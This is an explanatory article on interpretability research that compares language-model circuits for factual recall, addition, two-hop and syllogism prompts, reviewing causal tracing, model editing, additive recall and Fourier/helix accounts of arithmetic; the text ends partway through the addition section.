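# Factual recall, addition, two-hop and syllogism prompts as tests of different circuits in language models

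## Why different kinds of prompts are used to compare circuits

Circuit analysis is a branch of AI interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside. Researchers in the field try to find the part of a language model that produces a given behaviour, such as completing a sum, and to work out what that part does. They mostly study short prompts that leave a single word or number for the model to supply. Four typical ones, with their answers, are:

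- "The capital of Texas is" (Austin)
- "36+59=" (95)
- "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" (Austin)
- "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" (C)

A person would answer a factual recall prompt from memory, calculate the answer to an addition prompt, remember two facts for a two-hop prompt, and reason from the premises of a syllogism. A language model answers all four by predicting what comes next. Researchers compare circuits across these prompts to find out whether the model uses different internal mechanisms for each or largely the same ones. A short prompt chosen to make a model perform one kind of computation is called a *probe prompt*.

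### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) describe it as a shared communication channel, where each part of the model reads from the stream, performs a calculation and adds the result back. The output of an early part therefore stays available to every later part.

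The parts are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. A layer normally has several attention heads and one MLP block, and a model stacks many layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely answer.

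The model predicts the answer to the Dallas question from the vector at the last word, "is", but "Dallas" is at an earlier position. The MLP blocks working on "is" can't use information about "Dallas" until an attention head moves it there. The head could move "Dallas" itself, "Texas" if earlier layers have already looked up the state, or even "Austin". Much of circuit analysis is finding out which of these happens, and in which layer.

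### Circuits, features and interventions

A circuit is a small part of the model's computation graph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The simplest way to describe one is as a set of components, each an attention head or a whole MLP block. Li and Subramani counted 234 components in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, small open models from Google and Alibaba. These units are coarse, and a single MLP block takes part in many unrelated behaviours. The neurons inside it are often no more specific, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts.

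Many researchers work with features, which are directions or learned units in the model's activations that represent something a person can name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) got their features by training a transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks using units, few of which are active on any one prompt. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Their method holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. This is a serious gap for the syllogism, where attention heads probably do most of the computation.

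An attribution graph is a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run a clean prompt and a corrupted one (say, with Oakland in place of Dallas), copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and measure the effect on the output. They usually measure this effect by the logit difference, here the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento". In ablation, they replace a component's output with zero or an average and check what the model can no longer do.

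A probe prompt is just text and involves no training, unlike a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they represent a chosen concept. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a 2025 review of the field, mention linear probes for honesty and for space and time coordinates. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses "probe prompts" more narrowly, to mean the four or five variants of an original prompt that help a researcher label the features in the original's attribution graph.

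### What each prompt should demand

The case for comparing the four prompts rests on a set of guesses about what a model must do to answer them.

| Prompt | Where the answer comes from | Dependent steps | Components that should do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Texas is" | The weights, which store the fact | One | MLP blocks retrieve facts about Texas; attention heads carry the right one to the end |
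| "36+59=" | A computation on the numbers in the prompt | One sum, perhaps in several parallel parts | Attention heads bring both numbers to "="; MLP blocks combine them |
| "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" | The weights, used twice | Two: Dallas to Texas, then Texas to Austin | MLP blocks at two depths, with attention heads moving the intermediate result |
| "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" | The prompt | One inference that joins two premises | Attention heads that detect the repeated B and copy C |

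Of these prompts, the syllogism makes the source of the model's answer clearest. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) designed it to do so in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* by filling the premises with randomly chosen capital letters, about which a model has no stored beliefs. With "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", a model could produce "mortal" from memory without using the premises.

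Memory and computation are much harder to separate in addition. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, that work like entries in a lookup table. One group responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and promotes sums that end in 5. This table is stored in the weights, much as a country's capital is, but addition also requires the model to combine several such partial results.

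Chaining facts from memory appears to be harder for language models than chaining facts supplied in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered questions that chain several facts, without writing out their reasoning. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly with chains of up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts, accuracy was 37–64% with chains of two, even though the models knew every fact separately. This behavioural difference doesn't establish that the two tasks use different components, since one mechanism could work better on one kind of input.

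The "two steps" in the third row are also less certain than they look. *Layer-Order Inversion*, a 2026 paper on two-step questions, treats it as an open hypothesis that a model resolves the steps in order, from earlier layers to later ones. Part of the supporting evidence comes from models specially trained on multi-step questions. In other work, models still answered some two-step questions after researchers had removed the knowledge needed for the first step.

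### What one task cannot show

Suppose a researcher ablates an MLP block and the model can no longer complete "36+59=". The block might do arithmetic, or it might do something required for every prediction, in which case the model would also fail to name the capital of Texas. The addition experiment alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Li and Subramani object that a circuit can pass the two standard tests and still consist of general-purpose parts. The necessity test measures whether removing the circuit harms the behaviour, and the sufficiency test measures whether the circuit alone can reproduce it. Li and Subramani propose testing specificity as well, by ablating the circuit found for one task and measuring the damage to others. When they ablated whole components, removing a task's own circuit often harmed that task little more than removing another task's circuit did.

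To test specificity, researchers need several tasks that they can score in the same way, so they use short prompts with one-token answers. They can then measure success with a single logit difference. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for drawing attribution graphs, requires only that a behaviour can be expressed as one next-token prediction. Short prompts also keep the graphs manageable, because the number of active features grows with prompt length.

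The one-token rule causes problems mainly for addition. If a model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "95" into "9" and "5", a test of the next token checks only the tens digit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its arithmetic experiments because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B split most two- and three-digit numbers.

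### Double dissociation

The strongest result such a comparison can produce is a double dissociation, an idea from neuropsychology. Some patients with brain damage have a language disorder and no other obvious problem, while others have many problems but intact language. Psychologists usually take these opposite patterns as a sign of separate systems. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives an example involving closely related abilities, in which some patients can speak but not sing and others can sing but not speak.

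Showing that two tasks rely on different mechanisms requires dissociations in both directions, because one task may simply be harder. If a patient loses singing but keeps speech, singing may be the more fragile skill, which any injury would affect first. A second patient who loses speech but keeps singing rules that out. Likewise, if ablating a component of a language model ruins its answer to the two-step Dallas question but spares the Texas one, the two-step question may just be easier to disrupt.

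*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) applied this idea to language models. It cited brain imaging and people with aphasia (a loss of language, usually after a stroke) as evidence that language and thinking are separable in humans, and argued for assessing the two separately in models. Unlike neurologists, experimenters working on models can choose what to damage. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) sets one group of directions in a network's activations to zero, measures the loss of accuracy on two tasks, and then repeats this with a second group. A double dissociation requires that zeroing the first group mainly impairs one task and zeroing the second mainly impairs the other.

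*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to explain what heat-aging does to a rubber band. With its "language neurons" ablated, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, while ablating its "physical reasoning neurons" led to grammatical sentences with wrong physical conclusions. The example covers only one question, so it illustrates the pattern but is weak evidence for it.

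If the table is right, addition and the syllogism should dissociate in both directions, meaning that either can be damaged without harming the other. The two questions about capitals should dissociate in only one direction. Ablating the step from Dallas to Texas should harm only the longer question, but ablating the step from Texas to Austin should harm both. If researchers found damage that removed the answer to the Texas question but left the Dallas answer intact, it would suggest that the model reaches "Austin" by a different route in the longer prompt.

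Ablation can push a model into internal states that never occurred in training, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats the result as a stress test rather than a reading of what a component normally does. A double dissociation also does not prove that a model contains two separate modules. Two tasks could use the same components in different proportions, and one ablation could still impair the first task more while another impairs the second more.

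The prompts "36+59=" and "The capital of Texas is" require different abilities, but they also differ in wording, since the first is made of digits and symbols. Their circuits might differ for either reason. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled for this by posing the same calculations in numerals and in number words, and by adding a task in which the model only had to spell out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" without working it out. In the five models they studied, the required ability explained the similarity between circuits better than the vocabulary did. The four prompts above have no such controls, so comparing them alone can't show whether a difference between circuits comes from the ability or the wording.

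### Where the prompts came from

There seems to be no published standard that uses exactly these four kinds of prompt. The four are well-known examples, most of which became popular through two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* used "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for factual recall and "calc: 36+59=" for addition, chosen as one of the simplest things that most language models do competently. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), introduced the two-hop Dallas prompt. Replacing the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento". The syllogism is older and comes from Kim and colleagues, who worked mainly on GPT-2 Medium. For factual recall, "The capital of Texas is" is a closer comparison to the Dallas prompt than the Michael Jordan prompt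 would be, because it is the second half of the Dallas question.

Later papers took up the Dallas example faster than any other. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes 50 state-capital questions in the same style, *ADAG* (2026) repeats the analysis on Qwen3 32B, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends it to 100 questions about states and countries. Larger sets are useful because each graph traces only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out in their review that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

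*MIB* (Mueller et al., 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses four tasks chosen to vary the type of reasoning, the difficulty and the answer format: arithmetic, multiple-choice questions answerable from the prompt, grade-school science questions, and indirect object identification. In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Of the four tasks, only arithmetic overlaps with the prompts above. Li and Subramani used six tasks, and *Query Circuits* (2025) combines addition and multiplication with science and general-knowledge questions.

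*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses the Dallas prompt as an example of "factual recall", a term other researchers reserve for questions that depend on a single fact. Two papers that both report a factual recall circuit may therefore have studied different tasks.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and described their published cases as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. The Dallas and addition prompts are well known partly because the method worked on them, so circuits for less well-known prompts may well be messier.

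## Single-hop factual recall prompts

A single-hop factual recall prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the model must supply the object. In "The capital of Texas is", the subject is Texas, the relation is "has as its capital", and the object is Austin. The model must retrieve the object from its weights, but it doesn't need to find an intermediate answer first.

To answer a single-hop prompt about the capital of Texas, the model still has to combine the state with the attribute requested. Its weights hold many facts about Texas and the names of many capitals, but only Austin fits both. Research on these prompts mostly examines which components hold the facts and how the right fact reaches the last token position.

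### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (Seattle). They ran the model on each statement in three ways. In the clean run they stored every internal activation. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model lost track of what the subject was. The third run repeated the corrupted one but restored a single activation to its clean value. The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

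indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

This is activation patching with noise in place of a second prompt. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one residual stream vector, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from MLP blocks, whose contributions at that token had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

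Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP blocks at their corrupted values and restored the same vectors again. Restoring the vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, so those vectors had acted through the MLP blocks above them. Freezing attention made no similar difference. They therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output facts about it, and that attention heads in higher layers copy the result to the last token.

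They tested the idea by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one weight matrix W in an MLP block as a store of keys and values, where the key k represents a subject and the value v is what the block should output for it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a v that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ is proportional to the gap between v and the matrix's current output for k. C describes how keys vary across ordinary text, and including it keeps the edit from changing the outputs for other keys much. In 7,500 test edits of GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one nearly every time in the original wording and 96.4% of the time in paraphrases. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, it still gave the correct object the higher probability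 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which causal tracing had also identified.

### Enrichment and extraction

Causal tracing shows where in the model information about the subject is important, but not how the model selects the capital of Texas from the other facts it stores about Texas. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave what has become the standard account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model answered correctly. Their account has three steps, which they illustrate with the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple".

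In the first step, enrichment, early and middle MLP blocks add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at that token into vocabulary scores and measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top 50 included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention instead cut it by less than 30%.

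In the second step, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the final position. In the third, called extraction, attention heads at the final position use the relation to retrieve the matching fact from the enriched representation of the subject. To find the order of the steps, Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen words for a few layers at a time. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and the effect was largest in the middle and upper layers.

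The evidence that attention heads extract the answer is good but incomplete. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of attention in at least one layer had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. In nearly a third of prompts, attention never produced the answer outright. Before extraction, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't simply forwarding the most prominent fact.

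The account also suggests that attention heads store some facts themselves, as well as moving facts stored in MLP blocks. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own weights linked the subject to the object. The roles of MLP blocks and attention may also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) attributes recall mainly to early MLP blocks in GPT-type models and to attention in Qwen-type models.

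### Additive recall

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) tested Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, on 106 prompts across ten relations. They found a looser process than the standard account, which describes a sequence that ends with one component retrieving one fact. They used direct logit attribution to calculate how much each component adds to the logit of any possible answer. This method works because the residual stream is a sum and the final step from it to the logits is close to linear. They also split each attention head's contribution according to the words it came from.

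They found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and promote facts about it, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
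- MLP blocks at the final position mostly promote answers of the right type, as relation heads do.

"Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" shows how the two accounts differ. In the enrichment-and-extraction account, MLP blocks load the end of "Colosseum" with associations such as Rome, Italy and ruins. "Country" reaches the final position, and an attention head there uses it to extract "Italy". In the additive account, no component has to find the answer alone. The logit contributions in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues describe:

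| Contribution from | Italy | Rome | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MLP blocks | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Total | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

The subject heads favour Rome, the relation heads and MLP blocks favour Albania, and "Italy" comes first because all four components raise its logit. Softmax exponentiates logits, so a lead of 2.3 over Albania makes "Italy" about ten times as likely. Pythia's actual output for this prompt also ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania's second place is unsurprising if some components promote countries in general, but would be strange if the model only retrieved facts about the Colosseum.

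Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that suppress answers and found that, across the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. For capital cities, the contributions tied to the relation mattered most. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the answer) by 206%, compared with 67% for the subject heads.

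The two accounts are partly compatible. Both begin with an enriched subject, and mixed heads do something close to Geva and colleagues' extraction. The accounts differ on how much the relation determines which facts are retrieved. If the relation works as a query, the heads that read "Texas" should retrieve "Austin" only when the prompt is about a capital. The stray "basketball" is evidence that some heads retrieve the same fact whatever the relation, although Chughtai and colleagues allow that the relation can affect where those heads attend.

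When researchers use the logit difference to extract a circuit, the same prompt can yield different circuits depending on the wrong answer, which they may have chosen casually. If the wrong answer is Albania, subject heads contribute +2.0 of the total difference of 2.3 in the table and relation heads contribute −0.5, so the relation heads look useless or harmful. If it is Rome, the subject heads contribute −0.5 and the relation heads +1.5. Comparing "Austin" with "Sacramento" would mostly find the parts of the model that distinguish Texas from California, and would miss those that make it answer with a capital.

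### Knowledge circuits

Direct logit attribution measures what each component adds to the output, but not the connections between components. Yao, Zhang and colleagues mapped those connections, mainly in GPT-2 Medium, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024). They treated the model as a graph in which every attention head and MLP block can feed every later one. They set the signal along one connection at a time to zero, and deleted the connection if the probability of the right answer barely fell. The remaining connections formed the circuit for one type of knowledge, such as capital cities or the languages of countries.

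The circuits contained heads that carry subject information to the final token and heads that respond to the relation, much like those Chughtai and colleagues describe. In the circuit for "The official language of France is", the answer emerged after a late MLP block, and later layers raised its probability.

Yao and colleagues tested each circuit by running it alone and counting a success whenever the correct object was among the ten most likely tokens. Circuits with less than 10% of the graph averaged 73% success on the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full model. On new facts of the same types, the circuits averaged 47% and the full model 44%. Random circuits of the same size scored zero.

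In some cases the circuit did far better than the model it came from, which means it wasn't a faithful copy. On the languages of countries, the full model succeeded with 16% of new facts and the circuit with 75%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components had been adding noise. The circuit may instead promote common languages in general, which would often put the right one in the top ten without any recall.

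GPT-2 Medium itself scored zero on the new capital-city facts, as did the circuit. A researcher using "The capital of Texas is" should first check that the model knows a good number of capitals.

### Localisation and editing

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the causal tracing effect at a given layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

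"Does Localization Inform Editing?" found no positive relationship between tracing results and edit success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

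Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing explained the most in the variant most like it, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, but even there it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

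Hase and colleagues think causal tracing measures where a model carries information while it answers, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. An edit in one layer could override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact, which would help explain why edits succeed in blocks that don't currently hold the fact. Additive recall also helps explain how an edit could override other layers, because if the answer is a sum, one large new term can outweigh the old ones whichever layer adds it.

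A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component belongs to the original circuit. Ablation and activation patching test this more directly because they measure what the component was already doing.

### Facts in the embeddings

Recent theory raises a different doubt about where models store facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer that must memorise R facts about each of N subjects. Theorists usually assume that each subject has a random embedding and that the attention or MLP weights store every pairing of subject and fact, so the number of those weights must grow in proportion to N × R.

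Ravfogel and colleagues proved that the model can store the facts in the subject's embedding instead. Each embedding is a stack of R answers, one per relation, and a small MLP selects the answer for the relation in the prompt. The embedding needs only 6R log N + 1 numbers, where N is the number of subjects, so doubling N lengthens each embedding by a fixed amount. The width of the MLP grows in proportion to R log N.

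The facts still take up memory, however. There are N embeddings, so the total number of parameters is similar to before. The saving is in computation, because a model looks up only the embeddings it needs but has to run its MLP at every position.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on made-up facts, and the models learned a structure of this kind. Given suitable new subject embeddings, the MLP retrieved entirely new facts without retraining, so it had learned to select facts rather than store them. Ablating the MLP would still destroy recall, so an ablation experiment alone would wrongly suggest that the facts were stored there. Their theorem also has a version that uses attention heads and no MLP, so two models could store the same facts in the same way and have quite different circuits.

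It is uncertain how much of this applies to large pretrained models. Many subjects, such as the Space Needle, span several tokens, so no single token's embedding could hold the facts about them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure might form in intermediate layers, where it would closely resemble the enriched subject in the standard account. Their experiments on pretrained models are preliminary.

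### Using edits to find features

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edit facts to search for the features that represent them, rather than to confirm where a fact is stored. They draw an attribution graph for a prompt in Gemma 2 2B, use MEMIT to change one fact (for example, moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome), and draw the graph again. Features that disappear may represent the old fact, and features that appear may represent the new one. These candidates include features for each city's name, history and geography.

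A single edit changes many more features than those related to the edited fact. Across 500 edits, features that appeared after the edit made up 94.4% of the graph on average. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features changed on prompts about similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, and kept only features that changed more than almost all features did on those prompts. This reduced the shares to 14.0% for the new fact and 3.2% for the old one.

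They then tested groups of features on 24 edits by patching them in the unedited model. The top 5% of features for the new fact raised its logit by 9.98, while the same number of features ranked by their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. For suppressing the old fact, ranking by influence did about as well, and it did better when both methods were restricted to features that passed the control test. This is disappointing for the study of ordinary recall, because the model learned the old fact in training. The new fact's features may partly reflect how MEMIT writes facts, and Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that MEMIT writes them where training would have.

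The edit also makes the graph less reliable. Friedman and Song use a transcoder trained on the unedited model. After the edit, a score for how well the transcoder stands in for the real MLP blocks fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but hardly changed on prompts about other subjects.

### Choosing factual prompts

In "The capital of Texas is", the relation comes before the subject, so the position of "Texas" can attend to "capital" and the model could look up "Austin" there. If it does, a patching experiment would show that the information moved from "Texas" to the final position already specifies "Austin". In "Texas has the capital city of", the relation comes after the subject, so at "Texas" the model can only gather general facts about Texas.

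Word order also matters because, as Geva and colleagues found, blocking attention to the first token of a prompt substantially impairs GPT-type models, whatever the token is. When they left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. A strong effect at the first position across many layers is the sign of this problem. Starting every prompt with the same neutral word should help. One option is "Fact:", which Chughtai and colleagues added because it slightly improved accuracy.

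The object should be a single token, or at least have a first token that identifies it. Geva and colleagues counted "Wash" as a correct start to "Washington", which is reasonable for one prompt but risky when comparing two answers. If the right and wrong answers share a first token, as "Santa Fe" and "Santiago" might in some tokenizers, the logit difference is zero even if the model can recall the fact. Prompts with several good answers cause a similar problem. "The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France", so the correct token gets a low probability and it looks as if the model failed to recall the location.

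Some prompts already contain the answer. Chughtai and colleagues excluded "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of" because a model can answer it by copying "Sydney". "The capital of Oklahoma is" has the same flaw because the answer is Oklahoma City. If such prompts were included, attention heads that copy earlier words would appear in the recall circuit and make it look more like the syllogism circuit than it should.

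Rare facts are harder to study than frequent ones. The noise in causal tracing can't remove more probability than the model originally gave the answer, so if a model gives "Pierre" only a 5% probability of being the capital of South Dakota, every effect will be small and hard to tell from chance. Researchers usually keep only facts that the model gets right, as Geva and colleagues and Hase and colleagues both did. But this favours well-known facts, and the resulting circuit may not describe how a model recalls obscure ones. Chughtai and colleagues found additive recall for less common answers too, often with weaker contributions from individual components.

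Finally, a model can guess from the relation alone. Relation heads and MLP blocks promote capitals whatever the subject is, so a model that defaults to one capital will sometimes be right by luck. If replacing Texas with Ohio or an invented state doesn't change the answer, the model isn't recalling anything about Texas. In a circuit experiment, corrupting the subject would then barely change the answer, and the circuit would consist mostly of components that respond to the relation.

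## Two-number addition prompts

A model could store the answer to "36+59=" in its weights, just as it stores the capital of Texas. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a model with billions of parameters has room for all their sums. But there are a million ordered pairs from 0 to 999, and most of those sums probably appear rarely or never in training text. Unlike state capitals, sums follow a rule, so a model that has learned even part of the rule can answer sums it has never seen.

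The answer must also be exact. A component that promotes capitals in general rules out nearly every other word on a recall prompt, but if the answer to an addition prompt is 95, a component that promotes numbers of about the right size still leaves 94 and 96 as candidates, and both are wrong. Researchers therefore expect the model to combine the two numbers in some way rather than retrieve a finished answer.

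The textbook way to combine them is column addition, which *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sets out in three equations. Counting columns from the right, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry coming into it. Then:

rᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ, the answer's digit is rᵢ mod 10, and the next carry is ⌊rᵢ / 10⌋

Column addition works out the units before the tens. For 36+59, the units column gives 15, so the digit is 5 and the carry is 1, and the tens column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. A language model has to produce "95" all at once if the number is a single token, or the 9 before the 5 if each digit is a separate token. Studies of large models that answer directly have mostly found methods other than column addition.

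### The circuit in outline

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the components behind arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts in numerals, 100 for each of the four basic operators, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They paired each prompt with a random second prompt, such as "21+17=", and patched in the second prompt's activations one attention head or MLP block at a time.

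In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the final position. The first MLP block processed the operands and operator in place. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then wrote the answer at "=", where a linear probe could recover it from layer 16 onwards. When Nikankin and colleagues fixed every component outside this circuit at its average output, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance on average. Stolfo and colleagues had found a similar layout in 2023.

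Researchers would expect this pattern for addition. But the circuit included most of the model's MLP blocks, so listing its components explains little about how the model arrives at 95. The main accounts of addition therefore describe what happens inside the blocks, or how the residual stream represents numbers.

### Fourier features

The Fourier features of a number n with period T are the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). They give the position of a clock hand after n steps if it goes round once every T steps. With T = 10, the position gives the last digit of n but not its size. With T = 100, it gives the rough size of a two-digit number, but neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart.

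In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found Fourier features in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it on sums of two numbers up to 260. The prompts were phrased in words, such as "Put together 15 and 93", and the model got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They converted the residual stream into vocabulary scores after each of the 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top prediction was seldom right but often within 10 of the answer. They take this gradual convergence as evidence against memorisation, since a model retrieving a stored sum should reach it in one step.

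Some components promoted every number close to the answer. Others promoted every number with the right remainder, such as the MLP block in layer 33, which favoured even numbers when the answer was 108. Zhou and colleagues then filtered either the long periods (rough size) or the short ones (remainders) out of the components' outputs. Accuracy fell as follows:

| Filtered components | Rough size removed | Remainders removed |
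|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP blocks | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing information about rough size from the MLP blocks caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. Removing remainders from attention caused errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes its remainders. But removing remainders from both (bottom row) did far more damage than removing them from attention alone, so the MLP blocks must also compute some of the remainders.

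The periodic code seems to come from pre-training. GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy but had no periodic features. GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% from random weights, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen, pre-trained number embeddings.

The paper's evidence for other models is less direct. In its tests, 93% of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10, as were all those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Fourier features could produce this pattern, but so could column addition that drops a carry.

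### Rotation on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, without fine-tuning, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models represent a number a by its position on four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line that grows with a. They call this nine-number code a generalised helix, because a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

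To test whether GPT-J uses this helical code for numbers, researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first operand and patched in the right one. Patching the full residual stream vector raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. Patching only a helical approximation of the vector raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for an approximation from principal component analysis (PCA), a general-purpose compression method, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix keeps most of what the model needs for addition, although it did worse than PCA on some other tasks, including division.

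On a circle, adding numbers means adding turns and ignoring any that are complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting method the "Clock" algorithm. For 36+59 it works like this:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum of turns | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/5, or 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, or 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
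| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

This method has no separate carry step. On the period-10 circle, the complete turn brings the hand back to where it started, and on the period-100 circle, the hand has moved the full 95 steps. The straight part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195, which share the same position on both circles.

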